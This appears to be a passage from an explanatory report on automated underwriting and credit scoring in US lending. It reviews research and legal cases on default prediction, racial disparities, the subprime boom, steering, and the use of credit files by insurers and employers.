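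Gates and colleagues also applied the 1995 and 2002 rules to mortgage applications from 2002. The 1995 rules would have accepted 51.8% of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 rules 83.4%. Gates and colleagues report that the earlier study had found a particularly large rise in acceptance for minority families, and that the software predicted default better than underwriters did for both minority and other borrowers.

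Other scoring systems did not necessarily have the same effect. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002) studied one bank's custom model in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*. According to Gates and colleagues, strict use of that model led to more refusals of low- and moderate-income applicants. The model relied on a narrow set of variables, such as income and inquiries from finance companies, so it could miss strengths elsewhere in an application.

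### Statistical rules and larger loans

Automation changed both the speed of decisions and the rules behind them. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, revised 2026) separates the two effects by comparing lenders that adopted different systems. Loan Prospector used new statistical rules from the start, while Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter at first automated the old manual guidelines. Early adopters mostly chose the system of whichever company already bought their loans. Both groups automated at about the same time, but at first only the Loan Prospector lenders used new rules.

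The researchers compared how the two groups' lending changed between 1992 and 1996:

effect of the new rules = (change at Loan Prospector lenders) − (change at Desktop Underwriter lenders)

They made the comparison among borrowers in the same ZIP code and income quartile whose loans went to the same type of buyer. Their main outcome was the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income. At 1995 interest rates, payments, taxes and insurance on such a loan took about 27.5% of income. A household that paid another 8.5% of its income toward other debts would reach the traditional limit of 36%.

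The new rules raised the share of these large loans by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 22%, and the average loan grew by about 5% of the borrower's income. Trade reports from the time help explain why: Loan Prospector sometimes accepted applicants whose debts took up to 72% of their income if they had strengths such as a high credit score or a large down payment. The effect was close to zero for government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which still had to meet other rules. This makes it less likely that the Loan Prospector lenders were simply more aggressive.

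Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that borrowing grew across the income distribution, with low-income borrowers gaining no more than others. Their evidence therefore supports the promise of more credit better than the promise of special help for people outside the mainstream market.

More credit also raised house prices. In ZIP codes where the market share of early Loan Prospector lenders was one standard deviation higher, prices rose an extra 1.8% over three years. Existing owners gained, but buyers had to use some of their new borrowing power to pay more for the same houses. Approval rates don't measure this cost, which also falls on people who never apply for a loan.

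Prices in different places also began to move more closely together. When many lenders use one system, a change to its rules reaches all of their markets at once, whereas underwriters using their own judgment would have adjusted at different times. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that prices moved together more closely in pairs of counties whose lenders shared a system. Underwriters' inconsistency was unfair to applicants, but it may have kept one bad rule from spreading everywhere.

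The gain in speed was small by comparison. Early adopters took about four days less than similar lenders to get from application to closing.

### Automated processing without credit risk

The Paycheck Protection Program, the federal government's emergency loan program for small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, provided a test of automation without scoring. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan in full and set its size as a fixed share of payroll. Lenders therefore had no reason to predict default, but they had to choose whom to serve first because some received hundreds of times their usual number of applications.

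In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used names and locations to estimate the race of business owners for 4.2 million loans. Financial technology (fintech) lenders, the most automated group, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned businesses.

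These differences could reflect who applied where, so the researchers also studied smaller banks that began using outside software to process applications partway through the program. Black-owned businesses had received 4.4% of these banks' loans, and automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks. The increase was 4.3 points after the researchers adjusted for the businesses' size, location and other characteristics. Much of the benefit therefore remained after setting aside two advantages of automation, that it makes small loans cheaper to process and lets a bank serve places where it has no branch.

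Another comparison used about 280,000 applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one almost at random to a conventional or a fintech lender, without letting applicants choose. Black-owned businesses sent to fintech lenders were as likely as others to get a loan. Those sent to conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan at all.

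Automating a bank also had a larger effect in areas with more hostility toward Black people, which Howell and colleagues measured using racially charged internet searches and tests of bias, among other measures. Lenders faced no losses from default, so a wish to avoid risky borrowers cannot explain this pattern. This is the clearest evidence from before-and-after comparisons of lenders that taking decisions away from staff can reduce discrimination. However, the software mainly verified payrolls and processed paperwork, so the study cannot show that credit scores treat people fairly. A bank that automated its paperwork but used a flawed scorecard for ordinary loans could reduce discrimination by its staff while increasing unfair treatment through the scorecard.

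### What remains after the software's recommendation

By the late 2010s, software assessed most mortgage applications before an underwriter made the final decision. In 2021 The Markup, an investigative news organization, analyzed public records of conventional home-purchase applications from 2019. It reported that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Industry groups objected, as lenders had in the early 1990s, that the public data lacked important facts. The main missing fact this time was the credit score, which the government collects but does not publish.

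In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including credit scores and the software's recommendations. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows how the gaps shrank as the researchers compared increasingly similar applicants.

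| What the comparison holds constant | Black–white gap (points) | Hispanic–white gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| The recommendation plus credit score, debts, down payment, income, lender, place and other details | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The industry's objection was mostly right about the size of the gap. With a white refusal rate of 8%, a gap of two percentage points makes Black applicants about 25% more likely to be refused, not 80%, though the two studies covered different sets of loans. Lenders still refused Black applicants more often than the available facts could explain.

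The software is not allowed to use race or neighborhood, yet Bhutta and colleagues calculated that the Black–white gap would still have been about 9 points if lenders had followed its recommendations exactly (first row). Lenders refused applicants of every race more often than the software did, so removing underwriters would have raised approvals for every group but left the gap roughly the same.

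Underwriters added to the disparity among similar applicants. They were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom the software had approved, and to approve a white applicant whom it had not. Bank examiners worry about these overrides, but some may have been justified. An underwriter might have found that an applicant could not prove their income or that an appraisal came in low.

Bhutta and colleagues examined whether the last 2 points reflected discrimination or risks missing from their data. Among applicants who looked identical in the data, the software recommended turning down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants. That difference had to come from other information the software used, such as applicants' savings. The researchers also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained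 racial gaps, and the least strict had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues concluded that strict standards for things like savings caused at least part of the gap.

That conclusion is plausible, but the pattern could have another explanation. Suppose every lender discriminates to the same degree, refusing Black applicants 25% more often than identical white ones. A lenient lender that refuses 4% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and a strict lender that refuses 12% would have a gap of 3 percentage points. The racial gap would then rise with strictness even if Black and white applicants had the same savings.

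The improvement since 1990 is still substantial. In Boston, lenders would have approved similar white applicants in 8 of every 28 cases where they refused minority applicants. In the 2018–19 data, the figure for Black applicants was about 2 in 18. Automation probably contributed, but regulators had also stepped up enforcement after the Boston study, and Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with the law. Unexplained gaps at fintech lenders, the most automated, were if anything slightly larger than at other lenders, which suggests that automation was not the main cause of the improvement.

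The version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), gives the same estimate of 1 to 2 points. The American Bankers Association's magazine, *ABA Banking Journal*, had publicized an earlier version in *Fed study finds 'limited role' for racial bias in mortgage lending* (2022). Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also used the expanded data and found that the gaps shrank after they accounted for borrowers' creditworthiness, but they called the remaining gaps "economically meaningful". Both "limited" and "economically meaningful" can be fair descriptions, because a 2-point gap is small beside the 9-point gap but would mean 20,000 more refusals among a million Black applicants.

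What a study holds constant also affects what it measures. Comparing people with the same credit score shows whether a lender treats them alike, but it assumes the score is a fair measure. The estimate of discrimination then leaves out any part of the gap explained by unfairness in the score itself, such as the noise that Blattner and Nelson found in thin files.

### Online lenders and interest rates

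An approved borrower can still pay too much, but differences in price are hard to interpret because lenders normally charge more for risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* by studying mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. These companies bear the cost of defaults and charge lenders for it based on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both measures, the lender pays the same charge for each and has no reason based on default risk to charge one of them more.

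In a 2018 draft, Bartlett and colleagues found that minority borrowers paid 0.08 percentage points more interest on home-purchase loans at both traditional and fintech lenders, or roughly $10 a month on a $200,000 mortgage. The published version estimated the total cost to Black and Hispanic borrowers at more than $450 million a year. It again found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for guaranteed loans, but smaller gaps at fintech lenders for some government-insured loans.

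NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of a 2019 draft, reports that lenders who dealt with people in person refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers blamed human bias, because a lender loses money by refusing a profitable, guaranteed loan. Overcharging is profitable, however, so lenders don't have the same financial reason to avoid it. Software could learn to quote higher rates to people who are less likely to shop around, and if those people more often belonged to minority groups, a racial gap in rates would follow even without prejudice.

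Bhutta and colleagues dispute the evidence on refusals. They report that the published paper found gaps of 7 to 10 points, but object that these estimates leave out credit scores and other key facts. Lenders had pointed to the same weakness in the early 1990s and again in 2021. When Bhutta and colleagues included those facts, they did not find that fintech lenders treated applicants more equally.

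They also found much smaller differences in price. In 2018 and 2019, Black borrowers paid 0.01 percentage points more than similar white borrowers and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.02 points more, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. The unexplained difference in upfront fees was $40 for Black borrowers and $80 for Hispanic borrowers. Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since much of Bartlett and colleagues' evidence covers 2009 to 2015. Fees also matter because a borrower can often pay more upfront for a lower rate, so comparing rates alone may make this choice look like discrimination.

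A price difference that one borrower would hardly notice can still be worth a regulator's attention, because it adds up across many loans. In slides from 2019, Bartlett and colleagues calculated that each extra 0.01 percentage point on minority borrowers' mortgages would cost those borrowers $160 million a year in total.

### People who never reach a refusal

All of the refusal rates depend on who applies. Suppose 100 people want a mortgage and 70 of them qualify. If everyone applies, the lender refuses 30%. If a loan officer first talks 20 of the unqualified people out of applying, the lender makes the same 70 loans but refuses only 10 of 80 applicants, or 12.5%. If the officer instead discourages 20 qualified people, the lender refuses 30 of 80 applicants, or 37.5%, and none of the 20 are counted as refused.

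Turner and colleagues reviewed tests from the 1990s in which people of different races, with matching finances, asked lenders about mortgages. In most of the cities studied, loan officers gave minority testers less information and less time, and quoted them higher interest rates.

Bhutta and colleagues looked for similar discouragement in recent lending by comparing the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders with the number of formal applications. If lenders were turning minority borrowers away early, those borrowers' checks should have led to applications less often than white borrowers' checks. Among borrowers with similar scores, Black borrowers' checks led to applications slightly more often than white borrowers' checks, and Hispanic borrowers' checks slightly less often. This is fairly reassuring, but the method covers only people who already had a mortgage, which leaves out first-time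 buyers. It also misses anyone who stayed away for fear of refusal. In a 2019 survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to fear that a lender would turn them down.

People also remain involved after the software makes its recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service, for example in closing loans on time. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Some applicants may have lacked the documents, while others may have received less help with the paperwork from their loan officer.

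## The subprime boom and uses of scores beyond lending

Subprime mortgage lending in the United States grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008). Subprime loans cost more than standard ones and go to people whom lenders consider riskier, so the boom reached many borrowers whom mortgage lenders would once have refused. Anyone who judged lending by how many applicants were refused had reason to see this as progress. Then house prices fell, and by the end of 2009 almost 16% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure, according to *Evidence and Actions on Mortgage Market Disparities* (Courchane and Ross, 2018).

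### From a yes or no to a price

For decades lenders used scores mainly to accept or reject applicants. A bank offered a loan at one price and rarely adjusted the price to the score, as Rona-Tas notes in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*. But a lender that knows the default rate for a given score can calculate what it would have to charge someone below the cut-off.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, needs a return of 5%, and loses 40% of the money when a borrower defaults. If *d* is the probability of default, the lowest interest rate *r* it can accept is the solution to

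(1 − *d*)(1 + *r*) + 0.6*d* = 1.05

*r* is 5.9% for a borrower with a 2% risk of default and 11.1% for one with a 12% risk. A lender that used to refuse everyone above a 5% risk can now lend to the second borrower without losing money. The formula treats the risk as fixed, although a borrower who pays nearly twice as much interest is more likely to fall behind.

Countrywide, one of the largest subprime lenders, set rates from a grid that combined the borrower's credit score with the size of the loan relative to the home's value. It had different rates for borrowers who documented their income and those who did not. Other subprime lenders priced loans in roughly the same way.

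A lender that keeps its loans eventually runs out of money to lend. Securitization removes that limit by letting the lender sell its loans to a firm that pools thousands of them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The firm usually divides the pool into slices, called tranches. The owners of the lowest slice take the first losses, so the top slices can look safe even when the loans are risky. Investors never meet the borrowers and need a measure of risk that everyone accepts. Fishelson-Holstine explains that the FICO score became this measure because brokers, lenders, mortgage insurers, rating agencies and investors could all obtain it. Lenders securitized less than 30% of subprime lending in 1995 and more than 80% in 2006.

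In 2004, Fishelson-Holstine presented these sales as a benefit to borrowers, arguing that they gave lenders money for more loans and reduced the cost of credit. Fishelson-Holstine correctly predicted more lending but did not address whether the new borrowers could keep up their payments.

### Either side of 620

A loan officer can learn things that a credit score leaves out, such as whether an applicant's job is secure. Economists call this soft information, and they call scores and other easily verified facts hard information. If investors pay only for hard information, a lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to collect soft information.

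Keys and colleagues looked for this effect at a score of 620. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised lenders to be wary of borrowers who scored below 620. Freddie Mac called such a score a "strong indication that the borrower's credit reputation is not acceptable". Keys and colleagues argue that private investors in subprime loans adopted the same rule of thumb. A borrower scoring 621 was almost exactly as risky as one scoring 619, but the lender could sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily.

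Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. Among low-documentation loans, for which borrowers provided no proof of income, about twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10–25% more often within two years than those just below, though they should have been very slightly safer. That difference adds roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point to an average default rate of 5%. For borrowers who documented their income, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, with no significant difference in defaults. Proof of income may have made up for the missing soft information.

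Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011) offered another explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had directed lenders to use score cut-offs when deciding how closely to examine an application, and underwriting software spread the practice. On this account, lenders would have examined applicants who scored above 620 less closely even if they planned to keep the loans.

The two explanations differ over whether the chance of selling a loan jumps at a credit score of 620. Suppose lenders make 100 loans at 619 and sell 80, and make 200 loans at 620 and sell 160. Records of sold loans would show twice as many at 620 as at 619, although lenders sold 80% of their loans at both scores. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept, and found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at 620 and 660, but no matching jumps in the share sold.

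Keys and colleagues replied that this mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to private investors and one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample had been owned by both kinds of buyer at different times. Keys, Seru and Vig later studied loans that banks had kept as well. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), they again concluded that loan sales had affected screening, specifically for low-documentation subprime loans.

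Both sides agree that lenders were less careful in examining borrowers who scored just above a cut-off, and that more of those loans failed. They disagree about whether investors or underwriting guidelines caused this. In either case, a few points on a score determined how much attention an applicant got. But the effect was modest, and the comparison covers only people near the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how far lenders had relaxed their standards for everyone else.

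### Why models fitted to old loans failed

Rating agencies and investors used statistical models to predict how many loans in a pool would default. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that these models failed because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 100 applicants with the same score, 80 have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, while 20 are likely to lose their jobs and have a 50% risk. A loan officer who asks about work lends only to the first group, and 4 of the 80 loans fail. An officer who will soon sell the loans doesn't ask and lends to all 100, and 14 fail. A model fitted to the first officer's loans would predict a 5% default rate for the second officer's loans too, because the applicants' scores are the same.

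Scorecard developers had always lacked records of the people whom lenders turned away. As a result, they had earlier been unable to see how well some of these people would have repaid, and during the subprime boom they could not see how badly others would.

Rajan and colleagues first checked whether lenders had come to rely on hard information. Credit scores and the size of loans relative to home values explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict later defaults. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default within two years, but almost 14% did. The errors were larger for loans made in 2005 and 2006.

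| How the researchers built the model | Underprediction, 2005 loans (points) | Underprediction, 2006 loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted with loans up to the year before | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The last version used house prices that nobody could have known when the loans were made, but still predicted too few defaults. The errors were largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little documentation. When Rajan and colleagues tried the same method on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before the boom in loan sales, the average error was close to zero.

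Cheaper funding could also have led lenders to accept riskier people. But lenders should then have charged those people more, and interest rates among borrowers with the same score would have spread out. Instead, rates moved closer together. This is good evidence that lenders were ignoring differences between borrowers, but weaker evidence that loan sales were the reason. The researchers did not know how many loans each lender sold, and much else about the mortgage market changed in the same years.

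Several people had identified parts of this problem in advance. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behavior, a warning that applies to any forecasting model. Researchers at Freddie Mac found in 1993 that credit scores lost about a quarter of their predictive power over three to five years, while a mortgage can last 30. Gary Gorton and George Pennacchi showed in 1995 that a bank screens borrowers less carefully as it keeps a smaller share of a loan. They described this incentive precisely about a decade before the worst subprime lending, though they were not forecasting a mortgage crisis.

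A more specific warning came in December 2006, after lenders had already made most of the loans that would do the worst damage. *Automated Underwriting: Ten Years Later*, a post on the consumer-credit blog Credit Slips, pointed out that software gives invalid recommendations when underwriters enter false or unchecked information, and described mortgage fraud and sloppy underwriting as growing problems. The rating agency Standard & Poor's waited until November 2007 to raise its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation, by about 60%.

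### House prices, credit policy and fraud

There is a strong case that scoring was not the main cause of the crash. While house prices were rising, struggling borrowers could usually sell their houses or refinance. When prices fell and unemployment rose, many could do neither, and the low introductory rates on their loans expired. Rajan and colleagues' results suggest that falling prices explain about half of the remaining prediction error for loans from 2005 and 2006. Automated underwriting had helped raise house prices in the 1990s, but that does not make it responsible for the much larger boom and bust that followed.

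Lenders' policies also mattered more than the scores they accepted. Lenders accepted smaller down payments, and the share of subprime loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% to 45%. The average subprime borrower's score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so lower cut-offs did not cause the crash. Bubb and Kaufman cite research by Christopher Mayer, Karen Pence and Shane Sherlund that attributes the rise in defaults to weaker underwriting combined with falling house prices.

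Scoring may have encouraged some of this loosening. In 2004 Fishelson-Holstine wrote that one benefit of scores was that lenders could verify less about good applicants and look at the house from the street instead of getting a full appraisal. Checking less is sensible if the score already contains most of what the lender needs to know, but it is dangerous if the borrower's stated income is false, because a FICO score does not include income.

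Underwriting software probably approved few of the riskiest loans, since people typically still underwrote them by hand in 2006, according to the Credit Slips post. Scores mattered more for pricing these loans and describing them to investors. Securitization alone cannot explain why lending went wrong when it did. Bubb and Kaufman report that lenders securitized about 65% of new mortgage lending in 1993, close to the 68% of 2006.

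Fraud is harder to measure. The federal government sued Allied Home Mortgage, which called itself the country's largest privately held mortgage broker. In *U.S. V. Allied Home Mortgage*, Bharara (2011) accused the company's chief executive and others of using lies and false documents. An allegation against one company cannot show what share of all defaults came from fraud.

Some lawmakers recognized before the crash that a loan could harm the borrower. In the early 2000s, Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that required lenders making certain loans to have reason to believe that borrowers could make the payments. The laws also restricted loans on which the debt grows over time and repeated refinancing done mainly to earn fees. The legislators had identified the harm accurately, but strict enforcement did not last. They worried about abusive loan terms, which lenders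 could offer with or without a credit score.

### The same credit, a costlier loan

Traditional mortgage lenders charged the borrowers they accepted much the same price. Risk-based pricing introduced a range of prices, which made it possible to put someone in a costlier loan than their credit justified. Some critics in the 1990s had feared that low scores would push people into subprime loans, but many borrowers who got subprime loans had scores good enough for better ones.

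Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2018), in *What Drives Racial and Ethnic Differences in High-Cost Mortgages?*, studied home buyers in seven metropolitan areas from 2004 to 2007. Among buyers with similar credit scores and other risk factors, Black buyers were 103% more likely than white buyers to get a high-cost mortgage, and Hispanic buyers were 78% more likely.

More than half of the difference arose because Black and Hispanic borrowers more often went to high-cost lenders. The rest arose between borrowers at the same lender. In a 2016 version of the study, Bayer and colleagues attributed this to different treatment of equally qualified borrowers, mostly by high-risk lenders.

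Other researchers have found much smaller gaps. Courchane and Ross review a study that found Black and Hispanic borrowers did not pay higher interest rates on one common type of subprime loan. In earlier work, Courchane found that Black borrowers were 27 percentage points more likely than white borrowers to be in the subprime market, and that adjusting for credit scores and other borrower and loan characteristics reduced this gap to 1 point.

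Researchers disagree partly because they adjust for different characteristics. Suppose two buyers both score 700, and a broker gives the white buyer a prime loan at 6% and the Black buyer a subprime loan at 8% with a penalty for early repayment. A researcher who compares only subprime borrowers will miss the difference, because everyone with that loan pays 8%. Adjusting for the repayment penalty also hides it, since the penalty came with the loan. But some borrowers choose subprime loans for their features, for example because they can't document their income, so ignoring those features can make steering look more common than it was.

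The federal government brought one of its largest cases against Countrywide. The Justice Department alleged that between 2004 and 2008 the company charged over 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers more than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to risk, and steered thousands into subprime loans when similar white borrowers got prime ones. In 2011 the department announced a $335 million settlement, which comes to less than $1,700 per borrower.

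A settlement with Wells Fargo followed in 2012. The Justice Department alleged that about 30,000 Black and Hispanic people who borrowed through brokers had paid too much, and that the bank had steered about 4,000 into subprime loans. The department's headline put the relief at more than $175 million, but its updated announcement lists $184.3 million in compensation for borrowers who used brokers and another $50 million to help home buyers with down payments. Both lenders settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

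In both cases the department blamed the discretion that the lender gave loan officers and brokers. They could change the price the lender had set based on the borrower's credit, and they could place someone who qualified for a prime loan in a subprime one. These decisions resemble the overrides that bank examiners distrust. The credit-based price was the baseline for measuring how much extra the borrowers had paid.

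Brokers had a financial reason to exceed that price, because lenders paid them a bonus, called a yield spread premium, for selling a loan at a higher rate than the borrower qualified for. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, compared 1.7 million loans with similar credit scores and home equity. It estimated that a typical subprime borrower paid $5,222 more over four years on a $166,000 loan from a broker than on one directly from a lender, National Mortgage News reported.

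Borrowers of any race could face this extra cost, but Ambrose, Conklin and Lopez (2019), in *Preferential Treatment in Financial Contracts*, found that minority borrowers paid higher fees than similarly qualified white borrowers who used the same white broker. A flawed score could not easily explain that difference, because the researchers compared people with similar qualifications. Risk-based pricing still gave brokers the opportunity to charge more, since a market with a single price would have had no costlier loan for them to sell.

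Steering also predated mortgage scoring. Procaccini, in *Stemming the Rising Risk of Credit Inequality*, writes that in the early 1980s lenders began to offer expensive, risky loans in poor minority neighborhoods where they had refused to lend. The clearest early warning about brokers came in 2002, when the law professor Howell Jackson testified to the Senate Banking Committee. According to the Center for Responsible Lending (2005), he said that the average customer paid $1,850 through yield spread premiums, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid brokers more than others did. The harm he described already existed, but he testified two years before the period covered by the Countrywide and Wells Fargo cases.

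### Credit files at insurers and employers

Fair Isaac's staff expected early on that their method would spread beyond lending. Rona-Tas quotes a former salesperson who recalled plans to help the cosmetics company Avon find good sales representatives and to help the tax authorities choose people to audit. A project to select university students failed because nobody could agree on how to define good performance. Without that definition, analysts cannot sort past cases into "goods" and "bads".

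Car insurers do not have this problem, because they know which customers made claims. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to study the credit-based scores that insurers used, and the Commission reported in 2007. *Use of Credit Information beyond Lending* (Wu, 2010) cites its finding that Black and Hispanic people were strongly overrepresented in the lowest score categories. The Commission also found that the scores predicted claims. The Federal Reserve Board's 2007 study of credit scores likewise found both predictive accuracy and a disparity.

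Noel Capon's demand for a reason connected with debt has more force in insurance. A missed credit card payment is an understandable reason to refuse someone a loan, but a much stranger reason to charge a careful driver more for insurance. An insurer can answer, as scorecard developers did, that the prediction works.

Employers have less evidence to support their use of credit files. Wu, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, told Congress in 2010 that 47% of employers checked applicants' credit reports. The one study Wu knew of, from 2003, had found no correlation between credit history and job performance. Earlier that year, a representative of the credit bureau TransUnion had told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a link. Wu was arguing for a ban, and a single study cannot rule out a link for every kind of job. But David Hsia had pointed out that poor job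 performance is hard to measure, and employers had not overcome that difficulty.

Credit checks in hiring can also worsen the credit records they rely on. Someone who loses a job may miss payments, which damages the credit report and makes the next job harder to get. Errors in credit reports also do more harm in hiring than in lending. A borrower can correct the file and apply for a loan again, but an employer is unlikely to hold a job open while an applicant corrects a report. In a trial for a Federal Trade Commission study, 15 of 128 participants found mistakes serious enough to affect their credit scores.

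By 2010 eighteen states and the District of Columbia had considered restricting employers' credit checks on job applicants, and Oregon had passed a law. A ban should help applicants whose bad credit has nothing to do with their work. It could also lead employers to rely more on interviews or to demand more education and experience. A Black applicant with good credit might then lose evidence in their favor and face an interviewer's prejudice instead. William Fair had given senators a similar warning about scorecards in 1979.

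Congress had known for decades that credit reports affected more than loans. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people a right to know when a report had led a company to refuse them credit or insurance. The law addressed the danger of secret or inaccurate files, but not whether a person's debts should affect their insurance or employment at all. Wu objected directly to these uses of credit reports, at a time when nearly half of employers were already checking them.

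## What complaints, lawsuits and investigations found

An investigator who can read a lender's files and question its staff may find out which step of a decision went wrong. Studies of thousands of loan records rarely show that. But an investigation begins only when someone suspects a problem and persuades an agency or court to look, so the known cases are a poor sample of what lenders do.

### Who complains

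William Fair told senators in 1979 that lenders made tens of millions of credit decisions a year. That year the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers received complaints or other information about 135 creditors, according to *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980). The low number worried the department because other agencies were reporting enough violations to suggest that many creditors were breaking the law without its knowledge. Beneficial, a lender the department was suing, handled about 4 million applications a year.

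Applicants are also more likely to complain about a rude loan officer than about a variable in a credit formula that they have never heard of. Cases can therefore show that a harm happened and how, but not how often. Suppose 100 lenders discriminate through their officers and another 100 through their formulas, and applicants sue 10 of the first group and 1 of the second. Court records would then contain ten times as many cases about officers, although the two problems were equally common.

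### ZIP codes at Montgomery Ward and Amoco

In 1975 Montgomery Ward was the best-prepared defender of credit scoring, arguing that fairness meant an accurate, checkable calculation. On May 29, 1979, the Justice Department sued the company in a case developed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The complaint alleged that some of the reasons Ward gave rejected applicants were inaccurate or too vague, that others referred to factors it had not considered, and that it left out characteristics it had scored.

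Ward settled the same day. It agreed to send proper notices to people who had received inadequate ones, to stop using ZIP codes or similar geographic factors, and to pay $175,000 in civil penalties. The violations that the department listed, however, all concerned what Ward told applicants in its notices. No court decided whether the use of ZIP codes had harmed a protected group.

*Cherry v. Amoco* challenged the use of ZIP codes in credit decisions. Amoco, an oil company that issued its own credit card, included them in its scoring system and refused a card to a white woman who said she lived in a mostly Black neighborhood. In November 1979 a federal court in Georgia let her sue over alleged discrimination against Black people, even though she was white. The court also held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits credit standards that have a racially discriminatory effect.

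Cherry lost the following year because she had not proved that the formula, which counted her neighbors' debts against her, refused Black applicants more often as a result. The racial makeup of a ZIP code does not show which residents applied to Amoco, and a low rating for the area was only one of many factors in the score. To prove her case, she needed to know which applicants were Black, but Regulation B generally barred card issuers from asking, and nobody established whether the formula had that effect.

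### Overrides at Deposit Guaranty

In 1999 the Justice Department settled a lending discrimination case against Deposit Guaranty, a bank that scored applicants but let its loan officers override the scores freely. The American Bankers Association argued in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's credit-scoring series that the violations came from ignoring the scoring model, not from the model.

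Loan officers who override a scorecard can create a racial gap in approvals. Suppose a bank has 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and 60 in each group score above the cut-off. Officers refuse 3 of the 60 white applicants and 9 of the 60 Black applicants, and approve 10 white and 2 Black applicants who scored too low. The bank then approves 67% of white applicants and 53% of Black applicants, a gap of 14 percentage points. Without the overrides, it would have approved 60% of each group.

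The bank that took over Deposit Guaranty limited officers' authority to override scores and began reviewing any overrides they made. It also reviewed many refusals to see whether the applicant qualified for a different loan. The case supports the old hope that scoring would restrain prejudiced officers, but only if the bank makes them follow the score. It does not show that the scores were fair. The bankers' association was defending scoring, and a case about overrides gave little reason to examine the scorecard.

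### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his new Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap. Staff could not explain the decisions, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. New York's Department of Financial Services began investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

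After analyzing the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and the individual complaints, the department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances could still have different credit scores, debts and payment records, and the bank could point to such differences in the cases people had complained about. Some applicants had also assumed that being an authorized user on a spouse's card would count as much as holding the account. The department did criticize the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

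The analysis of 400,000 applications is much better evidence than a few anecdotes from well-known men, but it tested only whether the bank treated men and women with similar credit files alike. A bank that does so will still give lower limits to women whose files are thin because the family's accounts were in their husbands' names. The 1972 Commission had found lenders creating this problem by refusing married women accounts of their own. A bank that inherits the problem still passes the test of equal treatment for similar files.

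### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans had used the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

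The cohort default rate works much like a ZIP code. If two nurses have the same income, debts and payment record, the one whose college has the higher default rate gets a lower score because of other borrowers' defaults. Representative Leonor Sullivan's 1974 objection to judging people by a group's losses applies especially strongly here. The rate may still have helped to predict default, which was the usual defense of such variables.

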